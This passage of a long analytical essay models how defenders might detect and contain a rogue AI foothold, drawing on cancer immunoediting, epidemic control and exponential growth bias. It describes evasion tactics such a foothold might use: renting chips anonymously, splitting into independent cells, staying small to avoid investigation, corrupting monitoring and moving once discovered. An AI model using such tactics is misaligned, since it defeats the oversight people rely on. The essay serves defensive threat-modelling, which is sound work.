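People did more than physical traces to expose these programmes. A rogue AI with few human helpers would avoid some of that risk. But these governments controlled their own territory and police and could punish anyone who talked, while a rogue AI would have to hide inside countries whose authorities were looking for it. All of these programmes also eventually became known, so we can't learn from them how long the best-kept secrets last.

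### Cutting rogue AI off from chips

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that an AI able to pay for its own chips might be impossible to eradicate, because it could copy itself from one rented machine to another and start again from a single surviving copy. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off but thought they might persist like an endemic virus.

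A critic replied that rogue AIs would operate on the fringes of society while people tried to shut them down, and that they would also have to fool the police once they spent large amounts of money. The critic conceded that their crimes might be hard to prevent but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. The critic also argued that the AIs would be easier to detect the more work they did.

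Others doubted that anyone could cut off rogue AIs' supply of chips. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Another suggested that rogue AIs could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake start-ups, or move to countries with looser rules. They could also divide themselves into hundreds of independent cells, so police who found one would learn little about the others. But even this participant thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and did not claim they could reach 5% of all chips.

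The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people could eliminate a small foothold, and much less about whether it could grow large. Another commenter, however, thought skilled hackers could steal more than 90% of the internet's computing power and overtake the AI labs. The botnets are evidence against this, because most machines on the internet can't run a large model.

Renting chips in small amounts hides a small foothold much better than a large one. At 24 chips per account, a foothold needs 21 accounts for 500 chips and about 21,000 for 500,000. If each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of attracting an investigation, the small foothold would face an investigation about every four years, and the large one would face 21 a month. Dividing the large foothold into cells wouldn't reduce the number of investigations.

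Defenders could also make chips easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If manufacturers began registering every chip, untracked chips would soon matter less, because older chips quickly become a small share of the total. Rahman describes a proposal to verify a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to signals from known servers. If many chips stopped responding, that would be a warning sign. But tracking wouldn't reveal who was renting a registered chip, so cloud companies would still have to check their customers.

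### The cost of staying hidden

Rahman points out that a long secret training run gives investigators more time to find it, while a short one needs more chips, sites and money. If the hazard is proportional to size, the risk depends only on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. With the rising hazard from the first table, 544 chips running for two years have a 10% chance of discovery, and so do 5,440 chips running for ten weeks. If sites become conspicuous only above 10 megawatts, many small sites are safer. If every day carries the same risk at any size, using more chips to finish quickly is safer.

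A foothold can't outgrow the majority if it stops acquiring chips to stay hidden. With the same rising hazard of detection, a foothold that stays at 500 chips has a 78% chance of remaining hidden for five years. But if the world's stock of chips keeps doubling every nine months, the foothold's share falls by a factor of about 100 over that time. To keep its share at 1 part in 100,000, it would have to grow to about 50,000 chips, and its chance of remaining hidden would fall below 1%.

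These figures assume that a foothold of a given size stays equally easy to find as the industry grows. It may not, because 50,000 chips are easier to overlook among 5 billion than among 50 million. If the risk of detection depends instead on the foothold's share of the world's chips, the foothold could keep pace with the majority and still have a 78% chance of staying hidden. To keep a foothold of a given size as easy to find as it is now, defenders would then have to improve their search methods as fast as the world's stock of chips grows.

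## Cancer: when surveillance selects for what it cannot see

When defenders search for footholds, they remove the easiest ones to find first, so those that remain are harder to find. Biologists have studied this effect in cancer. A tumour starts as one cell in a body of roughly 30 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, a tumour one centimetre across has about a billion cells. Reaching that size takes at least 30 doublings, and the tumour is still only 1 in 30,000 of the body's cells. The body has far more resources than the tumour and constantly checks for abnormal cells, yet some tumours survive and kill the patient.

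Researchers long disagreed about whether these patrols prevent cancer. They largely gave up the idea after finding that "nude" mice, which have no thymus, developed no more tumours than normal mice. Then it turned out that nude mice still have some working T cells, the white blood cells that kill abnormal cells. In the early 2000s Gavin Dunn, Lloyd Old and Robert Schreiber developed a broader theory called cancer immunoediting, which has three phases:

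- **Elimination:** the immune system destroys abnormal cells before they form a noticeable tumour.
- **Equilibrium:** some abnormal cells survive, but the immune system stops them from increasing. *Novel strategies for cancer immunotherapy* puts the length of this phase at years or even decades.
- **Escape:** cells that the immune system can't recognise or attack multiply into a cancer.

In the growth model used earlier, removals exceed additions during elimination, match them during equilibrium and fall behind during escape.

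### Tumours that grew without an immune system

Vijay Shankaran, Schreiber and colleagues tested the theory in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001). They injected a cancer-causing chemical into normal mice and mice bred to lack working lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells. Tumours developed in 58% of the mice without lymphocytes and 19% of the normal ones, according to Washington University's *Four Key Findings*. Among mice left to age without the chemical, all 12 without lymphocytes had tumours after 15 months, half of them cancerous, while two of 11 normal mice had tumours, both benign.

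The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into healthy mice. Tumours from normal mice kept growing, but the healthy mice rejected eight of the 20 tumours that had developed without lymphocytes. The immune systems of the normal mice had already removed the tumours they could stop, so only those they couldn't stop were left to transplant.

Out of 100 mice without lymphocytes, 58 developed tumours. If the 40% rejection rate applied to all of these tumours, about 23 would be recognisable and 35 would not. Out of 100 normal mice, 19 developed tumours, apparently all hard to recognise. Surveillance therefore raised the proportion of hard-to-recognise tumours from about 60% to 100%, but didn't increase their number. These figures are rough because they rest on 20 transplants.

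Another test supports the idea that tumours escaped because they were less visible to the immune system. Some of the tumours that escaped had low levels of TAP1, a protein that helps cells display their contents to T cells. When the researchers added TAP1 to aggressive tumours, healthy mice rejected them, but mice without lymphocytes did not.

### Tumours held in check

In 2007 Schreiber, Mark Smyth and colleagues looked for the equilibrium phase. They gave mice a low dose of the chemical and set aside those that developed obvious tumours. The rest had small, stable lumps at the injection site. Washington University's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state* describes how lumps of this kind grew into full-blown cancers when the researchers disabled parts of the immune system. In the first experiments, they did this 200 days after the injection. According to LabOnline's *Editing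 cancer with the immune system*, some tumours still grew when the researchers waited up to 400 days, more than half a laboratory mouse's usual lifespan.

The immune system could still recognise cells in the dormant lumps, but cells that broke out on their own had become harder for it to detect. A rogue foothold that defenders contained but did not eliminate could likewise start growing again if the defenders cut their efforts or if some of its copies became harder to find.

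Organ transplants provide some human evidence, because recipients take drugs that suppress the immune system. *Fatal melanoma transferred in a donated kidney 16 years after melanoma surgery* (MacKie, Reid and Junor, 2003) reports a death from skin cancer that came from the donor. Doctors had removed the donor's melanoma 16 years earlier and believed it cured. CBS News reports that a second recipient developed the cancer but recovered. *Donor Transmission of Melanoma Following Renal Transplant* describes another case, in which the interval was 32 years.

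*Melanoma in Organ Transplant Recipients* counts 17 donors whose organs went to 44 people, of whom 35 developed melanoma and 24 died of it. Doctors are more likely to publish cases that go wrong, so these figures exaggerate the risk. In a British registry cited by *Clinical management of cancer after kidney transplantation*, only 15 of 30,765 recipients (0.05%) caught a cancer that was already in the organ.

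These cases show that cancer cells can survive unnoticed for decades. They are weaker evidence that the donor's immune system was holding the cells back, because the cells may have been dormant for other reasons. Anti-rejection drugs also stop the recipient's body from rejecting the cancer as foreign tissue. The mouse experiments avoid this second problem because the tumours stayed in the animals where they formed.

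### How cancer cells escape

T cells check other cells from the outside, by inspecting protein fragments that each cell displays on its surface in molecules called HLA. A mutated gene may produce an unfamiliar fragment, known as a neoantigen, that marks the cell as abnormal. A cancer cell can escape by losing the neoantigen, losing the HLA molecule that displays it, or disabling the T cells.

TRACERx, a British study of lung cancer, sequenced samples from several parts of each tumour to measure how often the first two happen. *Neoantigen directed immune escape in lung cancer evolution* (Rosenthal, Larose Cadieux and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 43 of 88 untreated tumours, some regions had lost neoantigens that every cancer cell once carried. Other cells still had the mutated gene but had switched it off, in some cases by attaching chemical tags to it.

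Loss of HLA is also common. Everyone inherits up to six versions of the main HLA molecules, and each displays different fragments, so a cell that loses one version hides part of its contents. The table gives results for two types of lung cancer from *MHC Hammer reveals genetic and non-genetic HLA disruption in cancer evolution* (Puttick, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

| Change in the tumour | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma |
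|---|---|---|
| Lost an inherited HLA version | 75 of 235 (32%) | 76 of 132 (58%) |
| Turned down an HLA version it still had | 30 of 49 (61%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |
| Neither | 13 of 49 (27%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |

Cancer cells often lose pieces of chromosome at random, so some HLA losses could be accidents. McGranahan, Rosenthal and colleagues (2017), in *Allele-Specific HLA Loss and Immune Escape in Lung Cancer Evolution*, simulated random losses and found that small deletions around the HLA genes were more frequent than chance would explain. In most tumours with HLA loss, only some of the cells had it, which suggests that it often happened after the tumour had started to grow.

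The body has a partial defence against HLA loss. Natural killer cells, another type of white blood cell, attack cells that lack some of the usual HLA molecules. Rosenthal and colleagues found more natural killer cells in tumours whose HLA losses should provoke such an attack. Defenders of computer systems can similarly treat a machine as suspicious when it stops sending activity logs.

Cancer cells can also suppress T cells that do recognise them. *Human biomarker navigator* describes cancer cells that produce more PD-L1, a surface protein that switches T cells off, or attract regulatory T cells, which normally restrain immune attacks. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be to disable or corrupt the defenders' monitoring systems.

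In *Subclonal immune evasion in non-small cell lung cancer*, Dijkstra, Vendramin and colleagues (2025) grew 81 cell lines from three patients' tumours and exposed tumour cells from each patient to immune cells. All three tumours contained some cells that the immune cells attacked and others that they largely ignored. An immune attack on such a tumour would tend to leave the evasive cells behind.

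Evasion doesn't always develop gradually. *Epigenetically driven and early immune evasion in colorectal cancer evolution* studied 29 bowel cancers and found that immune escape happened at about the time the cancer formed, and that later selection made little difference. *Evolutionary and immune microenvironment dynamics during neoadjuvant treatment of oesophagael adenocarcinoma* found no sign that treatment before surgery increased selection against neoantigens. Selection for evasion is well supported in lung cancer, but its strength and timing vary between cancers.

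### When detections fall

Defenders can misread their own success. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, 990 visible to defenders and ten hidden. Both groups double each month, and defenders then remove three quarters of the visible copies. The visible population therefore halves every month while the hidden one doubles.

| Month | Copies removed that month | Visible copies left | Hidden copies | Total left |
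|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,485 | 495 | 20 | 515 |
| 3 | 371 | 124 | 80 | 204 |
| 5 | 93 | 31 | 320 | 351 |
| 7 | 23 | 8 | 1,280 | 1,288 |

Detections fall by half every month, just as they would if there were no hidden copies. The total falls at first too, but by month seven it is higher than at the start and 99% of the copies are hidden. Removing the visible copies is still worthwhile, because without removals there would be 128,000 copies by then. But defenders can't use the number they find to tell whether they are winning. They need a measure that doesn't depend on the same detector, such as unexplained purchases of computing power. They can also plant test copies and count how many their searches miss.

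*Clonal driver neoantigen loss under EGFR TKI and immune selection pressures* (Al Bakir, Reading and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which doctors had such a measure. A woman with lung cancer received a personalised vaccine that trained her T cells to attack ten mutations. Tests found a strong T-cell response to one of them, a mutation in the gene *EGFR* that drove the cancer's growth. But eight months after she started the vaccine, she had new liver tumours, and a sample from one no longer carried that mutation.

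Tumour DNA in her blood showed that cells without the mutation were already present before the first dose and became more common during treatment. The vaccine may not have caused this increase, because she was also taking osimertinib, a drug that targets the same mutated gene and so favours cells without the mutation. *Personalized mRNA Neoantigen Vaccines in Cancer* also cautions that this is a single patient. It recommends targets that all the cancer's cells share and are unlikely to lose. *A comprehensive review of mechanisms underlying resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors* suggests targeting mutations in genes the cell needs to survive. For a rogue AI, the closest equivalents are chips and electricity, which it needs even if it disguises its use of them.

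### Releasing the brakes and combining treatments

Checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that block signals such as PD-L1 so that T cells can attack again. *Successful Treatment and Five Years of Disease-free Survival* describes a patient with melanoma from a donated organ who was still free of the disease five years after treatment with ipilimumab, a checkpoint inhibitor.

These drugs work best when T cells still have something to recognise. Tumour cells that have lost their HLA molecules or neoantigens gain an advantage during treatment, according to *Primary and acquired resistance to immunotherapy in NSCLC*. *A Darwinian Perspective on Tumor Evolution* gives another example of escape, in which some melanomas that progressed after treatment had mutations in *JAK1* or *JAK2*. Cells need these genes to respond to interferon, an immune signal that makes them display more of their contents. The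 drugs can also strengthen another brake on the immune response, regulatory T cells. *Colorectal Air–Liquid Interface Organoids Preserve Tumour-Immune Architecture and Reveal Local Treg Expansion* found that the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab increased the number of these cells in bowel tumours grown in the laboratory.

Treatment can work even when a cancer has lost HLA. *Donor-transmitted squamous cell carcinoma in kidney transplant recipient* (Fountoukidis, Jakuszewski et al., 2026) reports success with checkpoint inhibitors against a cancer whose cells lacked HLA. The cancer probably came from the donor, though genetic tests couldn't confirm this.

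Combining treatments makes escape harder because a cell must resist all of them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cancer cell in a million resists drug A and, independently, one in a million resists drug B. A tumour of a billion cells then has about 1,000 that resist A. If doctors give A alone, those 1,000 can grow back into a billion cells, about 1,000 of which also resist B. If doctors give both drugs from the start, the chance that any cell in the original tumour resists both is only about one in a thousand.

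That advantage disappears if a single change defeats both treatments. Osimertinib and part of the vaccine in Al Bakir's case depended on the same mutation, so cells without it escaped both. Methods of finding rogue AI can share a weakness in the same way. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show who is renting chips in a known data centre, so combining them adds little against a foothold that runs on rented chips.

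### Where a rogue AI differs from a tumour

Mutations in a tumour occur whether or not they help it, but a rogue AI could plan how to avoid detection. It could read about detection methods, test them on its own machines and change its behaviour before defenders start looking, so it might be hidden from the beginning, without first losing its more visible copies. Cancer cells also pass a useful mutation only to their descendants, whereas AI agents can share a trick with every other copy, much as the agents in OpenAI's tests shared working methods on a message board.

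Selection can still act on AI systems that don't plan. If developers discard every model that a monitor flags, they may end up with models whose faults the monitor misses. But copies of one model start out nearly identical, whereas the cells of a large tumour already differ, so a method that finds one copy may find them all until they change.

Unlike the body, defenders of computer systems can also redesign the host. Schreiber doubts that the immune system evolved to deal with cancer, since the disease mostly strikes people past their reproductive years. The immune system can't give every healthy cell a new marker that cancer cells would be unable to copy, but engineers can require programs to carry digital signatures. They can also replace every password, or wipe a machine and reinstall its software from a clean copy.

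Defenders can usually remove even undetected rogue software by wiping the machine it's on. Maersk rebuilt its network this way after the NotPetya attack, but doing the same throughout the world's data centres would be far more disruptive, and a foothold could return from any machine defenders missed.

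## What delay costs: epidemics and the misjudging of exponential growth

Wiping machines on that scale would take time to organise, and a foothold would keep growing while defenders prepared. If it doubles every *D* months and defenders start removing it after *L* months, they have to remove

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as many chips as it started with. Each extra doubling time of delay doubles the work. A 500-chip foothold that doubles every three months has 32,000 chips after 18 months, and half of them arrive in the last three months. If defenders can remove only a fixed number of chips a month, a long enough delay lets the foothold outgrow them altogether.

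Epidemics follow the same arithmetic while they grow exponentially. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, concludes that delaying the whole response by one doubling time would have doubled infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

### Detection lag and response lag

The delay *L* is the sum of the detection lag and the response lag, and both were long in the West African Ebola epidemic. The first known patient, a small boy in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus about three months later, in March 2014. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 8 August, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*. In Liberia, the reproduction number stayed well above one until mid-October and then fell below it, according to *Modeling the 2014 Ebola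 Virus Epidemic*. The response there therefore took about seven months to work, more than twice as long as detection.

Health workers can also know about an outbreak without knowing its size. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* estimates that by 6 July 2014 health workers had recorded only 18% of the Ebola cases in Montserrado, the county that includes Liberia's capital.

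Singapore acted much faster against SARS, a severe lung infection, in 2003. Its first cases appeared in late February, the World Health Organization issued a global alert on 12 March, and strict controls such as home quarantine began on 22 March. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* contrasts two escapes of smallpox from laboratories in Birmingham, England. In 1966 doctors didn't recognise the disease until about the 45th case, because Britain had already eliminated it. In 1978 they quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected.

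The first rogue foothold would have the same advantage as the 1966 outbreak, because its opponents would never have seen one before. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm more than three weeks before staff understood that their agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Cutting a month from either the detection lag or the response lag reduces the foothold's final size by the same amount. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag, but the response lag depends more on whether people have agreed in advance who may close an account or shut down a data centre. If the AI detects during the response lag that it has been discovered, it can also use the remaining time to move.

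### What makes an outbreak controllable

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when health workers can stop a disease without vaccines or drugs, by isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their contacts. Their answer rests on these quantities:

- *ρ* (rho) is the reproduction number before anyone intervenes or becomes immune.
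- *T* is the generation time, the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes.
- *u* is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, either because symptoms haven't started or because they never will.

The first two determine how fast the outbreak grows. Cases double in roughly 0.69*T*/(*ρ* − 1). If each patient infects three others after eight days on average, cases double in just under three days, and halving the generation time halves the doubling time.

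Now suppose health workers isolate a fraction *ε* (epsilon) of patients as soon as symptoms appear. The reproduction number falls to

*ρ*(1 − *ε* + *εu*).

Even perfect isolation doesn't prevent the *ρu* infections that the average patient causes before symptoms start. Isolation alone can therefore stop the outbreak only if *ρu* is less than 1, which means *u* must be less than 1/*ρ*. The table applies this condition to the ranges that Fraser and colleagues estimated.

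| Disease | Reproduction number | Transmission without symptoms | Reproduction number under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | 0.8 to 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% | up to about 10 |

SARS can be controlled even if many patients are not isolated. With a reproduction number of 3 and 11% of transmission occurring before symptoms, isolating three quarters of patients is just enough. Smallpox may spread too fast for isolation alone, but adding contact tracing brings it under control in the model. Isolation and contact tracing do not control influenza or HIV.

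Delay enters this calculation through *u*. A patient who reaches hospital two days after falling ill keeps infecting people during those two days, and the calculation treats those infections as if they had happened before symptoms. Such delays lasted throughout Hong Kong's SARS outbreak, though they shortened as officials urged people to seek care early. Hong Kong could control the outbreak despite them because SARS patients shed the most virus five to ten days after falling ill.

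SARS and COVID-19 are caused by related viruses, but COVID-19 patients, unlike SARS patients, often become infectious before they feel ill. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this difference may explain why SARS was far easier to control. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), likewise call transmission without symptoms a key reason why COVID-19 killed millions and still circulates, while SARS ended after about 800 deaths. With a reproduction number of 2.5, isolating people with symptoms can stop an outbreak on its own only if less than 40% of transmission comes from people without symptoms. If the figure is half, even perfect isolation leaves each patient infecting 1.25 others on average.

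Contact tracing can close that gap if tracers find enough people. In a study reviewed in *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention*, Joel Hellewell and colleagues simulated COVID-19 outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases. To stop most outbreaks, tracers had to find more than 70% of contacts when the reproduction number was 2.5, and more than 90% when it was 3.5. Outbreaks that began with more cases were harder to stop, so a late start adds work and makes success less likely.

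A later review of 32 studies, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, concluded that health workers have two to three days after a patient's symptoms begin to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of contacts. In one model it covers, tracing cut the reproduction number from 2.2 to 0.57. Evidence from real outbreaks also suggested that tracing reduces spread, but this evidence was much weaker because places that traced contacts usually took other measures too.

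For a rogue AI, *u* is the share of copying that happens before a copy does anything defenders can notice. Suppose each copy makes three more over its lifetime, half of them before it sets off an alarm. Removing every copy the instant it sets off an alarm would still leave a reproduction number of 1.5, so responding faster to alarms can't stop the growth. Defenders would have to look for copies that haven't set off an alarm, either by testing machines that seem healthy or by following passwords, payments and connections from known copies.

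### What a week would have changed

Several groups have estimated how many lives governments would have saved by acting sooner against COVID-19. In May 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman calculated that starting the same US measures a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total, and that starting them two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83%.

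Estimates for England differ more. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* put first-wave deaths at 48,600. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced them to 25,600, and locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* counted laboratory-confirmed cases and found that acting a week earlier would have prevented 74% of them. We can compare these results by calculating the doubling time that would produce each one.

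| Outcome | Change in timing | Effect | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | a week earlier | 55% fewer | 6.1 days |
| English deaths | a week earlier | 47% fewer | 7.6 days |
| English deaths | a week later | 173% more | 4.8 days |
| English confirmed cases | a week earlier | 74% fewer | 3.6 days |

The first of the two English studies moved only the lockdown date, while the second also moved the social distancing measures that had begun a week before lockdown. The uncertainty within each model is also large. The 95% range for deaths under an earlier lockdown ran from 15,900 to 38,400.

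All these estimates assume that people would have obeyed the same rules equally well a week sooner, when fewer of them knew anyone who had fallen ill. An earlier lockdown also leaves more people who can still catch the disease. According to the first English study, it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. A week made a large difference in all the estimates, but these uncertainties mean we can't tell whether it was a factor of two or four.

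### Why people underestimate exponential growth

People who have to decide whether to act early tend to misjudge exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* uses a definition of this bias from the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who described it as a widespread tendency to treat exponential growth as linear.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the bias in 1975 by showing people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and asking for the value five steps later. Continuing the exponential curve gives 22,026, but in many of their tests two thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the exponential value. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) note that the earlier answers fitted steady growth at less than a fifth of the true rate. They also found that seeing more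 of the series didn't help.

Jones's *Perception of inflation* (1984) objected that the participants didn't know what rule produced the numbers, so there was no single correct continuation. But the bias also appeared when the psychologist Gideon Keren stated the rule. He told Canadians that an object cost $3 and would rise in price by 70% a year, then asked what it would cost in 13 years. The correct answer is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. Jones pointed out that a quadratic curve through the earlier prices gives $55, much closer to what people said. People seemed to notice that the price was accelerating but not that it was compounding.

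Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in household finance, using surveys that asked Americans how much they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 months and what interest rate that implied. Almost everyone gave too low a rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for differences such as income and education. However, the test is an imperfect measure of the bias because a wrong answer may have little to do with compounding. Someone who repays $1,200 in equal monthly instalments pays about 35% a year rather than 20%, mainly because the debt shrinks every month.

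In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described a disease that would grow from under 1,000 cases to about a million in a month. When told that cases grew 26% a day, 90% of participants guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When told that cases doubled every three days, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. Participants did even worse when asked how many cases slower growth would prevent. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median guess among those who saw daily growth rates was 8,600.

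People who know about the bias still show it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that more than 80% of participants expected others to guess too low, yet they did so themselves. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), people forecasting a real outbreak also guessed too low for nearly every quantity. Those who answered on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number, tended to do better. A warning about a rogue AI would probably be easier to understand if it gave a doubling time instead of a count of machines.

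### Whether correcting the bias changes minds

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to recall the number of cases on each of the past five days. This was in March 2020, when cases were doubling about every three days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

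In a second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases kept doubling. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others. In a third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave answers 173% higher than those who guessed the total directly, and they also supported distancing more.

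Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020. They expected a smaller bias because the students had recently studied mathematics and had heard about exponential growth for months, but the bias was about as strong as before. Students who received the doubling rule and worked in steps gave answers 142% higher and were more supportive of limits on social contact. But their support for closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online did not clearly increase.

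The replication also found that 10% to 15% of the American participants in the original data may have clicked without reading, which would have raised the step-by-step estimates. Neither study followed people to see whether they acted differently. Explaining exponential growth seems to raise support for some measures, but it may not be enough to make people accept burdensome ones.

Extrapolating exponential growth can also overestimate an outbreak. The students learned that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the total for 9 April. A student who understood exponential growth would have counted five more doublings and answered 1.6 million. The number of confirmed cases that day was below 500,000, less than a third of that estimate, because people stayed at home and growth slowed.

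### The Ebola forecasts of 2014

Professional forecasters made a much larger error of this kind. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The two countries had reported about 19,000 by that date, so the projection was nearly 30 times too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* lists several other projections, including a worst case of 170,000 cases in Montserrado alone. Even a model in which the reproduction number fell over time allowed for more than 140,000 cases.

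Forecasts were slow to improve as new data came in. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* updated its forecasts every week and overestimated Liberia's cases six weeks in a row, even in a scenario that assumed transmission would slow. As late as November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) found that whether Liberia's epidemic appeared to be slowing depended on the model used. By the estimate given earlier, its reproduction number had already been below one for a month.

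Most of the population could still catch the virus, but people had started to avoid contact with the sick and to bury the dead more safely, and new treatment units were taking in patients. The projections turned out wrong partly because they helped persuade governments to send aid. It is unfair to judge a projection of what would happen without action as if it were a prediction, but anyone planning a response needs to know which one they have.

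### Which curves bend

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes exponential growth from sub-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes longer than the last. The equation for returns to size produces this pattern when its exponent is below 1. At an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the next two take about 34 and 40, and the sixth takes 60. Irregular reporting could easily hide the early slowdown.

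Changes in detection can also distort the apparent growth rate. In Montserrado, the share of Ebola cases that health workers recorded rose from 18% to 30% in the six weeks to 17 August. If true cases had doubled every three weeks, recorded cases would have doubled about every 15 days. Investigators who had just learned to recognise rogue copies would similarly see their count rise faster than the true number of copies.

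Defenders can get better evidence by looking at what might stop the growth. They can estimate how many vulnerable machines remain, as researchers did for Code Red, and check whether new copies are taking longer to find targets. They can also trace known copies to estimate the reproduction number. This number falls below one as soon as the foothold starts to shrink, while the cumulative case count keeps rising.

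During the Ebola epidemic, people changed their behaviour because they could see their neighbours dying. A hidden foothold gives nobody a reason to change passwords or check customers' identities. Its growth may slow as it runs out of easy targets, but public alarm won't slow it until it is detected. In this respect, its early growth is safer to extrapolate than Ebola's was. Once defenders respond openly, the earlier growth rate is of little use for predicting later growth.

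### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Responding to every alarm would waste resources and sometimes injure people. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had infected soldiers at an army base. The expected epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. During the Ebola epidemic, nine of the 11 treatment units that the US military built in Liberia never treated an Ebola patient.

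A simple calculation shows when waiting for proof is worthwhile. Suppose a response costs *C* now, whether or not the alarm is real, and its cost rises in proportion to the foothold's size. An investigation would settle the question but take *n* doubling times. If the alarm has probability *p* of being real, waiting leads to an expected cost of *p* · 2^*n* · *C*. Acting at once is cheaper when

*p* > 2^(−*n*).

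For an investigation that takes three months, the answer depends heavily on the suspected growth rate.

| Suspected foothold doubles every | Act at once if the alarm is more likely to be real than |
|---|---|
| month | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| year | 84% |

The calculation leaves out any harm the foothold does during the investigation. Including it would lower these thresholds. The thresholds are also lower for measures that are reversible and cause little disruption. An honest customer loses a few hours if a provider suspends their rented account until they prove who they are, so the provider can do this on weak evidence, but shutting down a data centre requires much stronger evidence.

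## How much of their resources defenders commit

Even a prompt response can fail if defenders put too little into it. Suppose the world's resources total 100 units. The foothold holds one and the majority holds the other 99, which are mostly used for work such as serving customers and training models. If people use only 1% of the majority's resources against the foothold, they commit 0.99 units, slightly less than the one unit the foothold can commit by using everything it has.

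More generally, let *s* be the foothold's share and *m* the mobilised fraction of the majority's resources. The two efforts are equal when *m*(1 − *s*) = *s*, or

*m* = *s*/(1 − *s*).

The table also shows the fraction needed if a unit of defence achieves only a tenth as much as a unit of attack, perhaps because defenders have to guard many places at once.

| Foothold's share | *m* needed to match it | *m* needed if defence is a tenth as productive |
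|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 10% | 11% | more than the majority has |

These figures slightly favour the foothold because they leave out its need to earn money and hide. Defenders can easily match a very small foothold, but only work that affects it counts towards *m*. A security team that spends its day on ordinary criminals counts only to the extent that its precautions also hinder a rogue AI.

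### Peacetime spending

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* draws on a survey of 587 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for companies' computer security. Their security budgets averaged 10.9% of information technology (IT) spending and 0.69% of revenue. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports another survey, in which security took 0.75% of revenue but only 5.8% of the IT budget. That survey also put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, which would make security's share of IT about 19%, so its averages can't all describe the same set of companies. The two surveys agree much more closely on security's share of revenue than on its share of IT spending.

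Larger companies seem to spend a smaller fraction of their revenue on cybersecurity. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports budgets of about $1 million at companies with up to $100 million in revenue, and more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. That is about 1% of $100 million and 0.3% of $10 billion. Some of the difference comes from economies of scale, since a large company doesn't need a hundred times as many security programs as a small one.

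The same article puts average growth in security spending at 5% in 2026, a rate at which budgets double in 14 years. But median growth was zero, and 55% of the 500 executives surveyed had flat or shrinking budgets, according to Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*.

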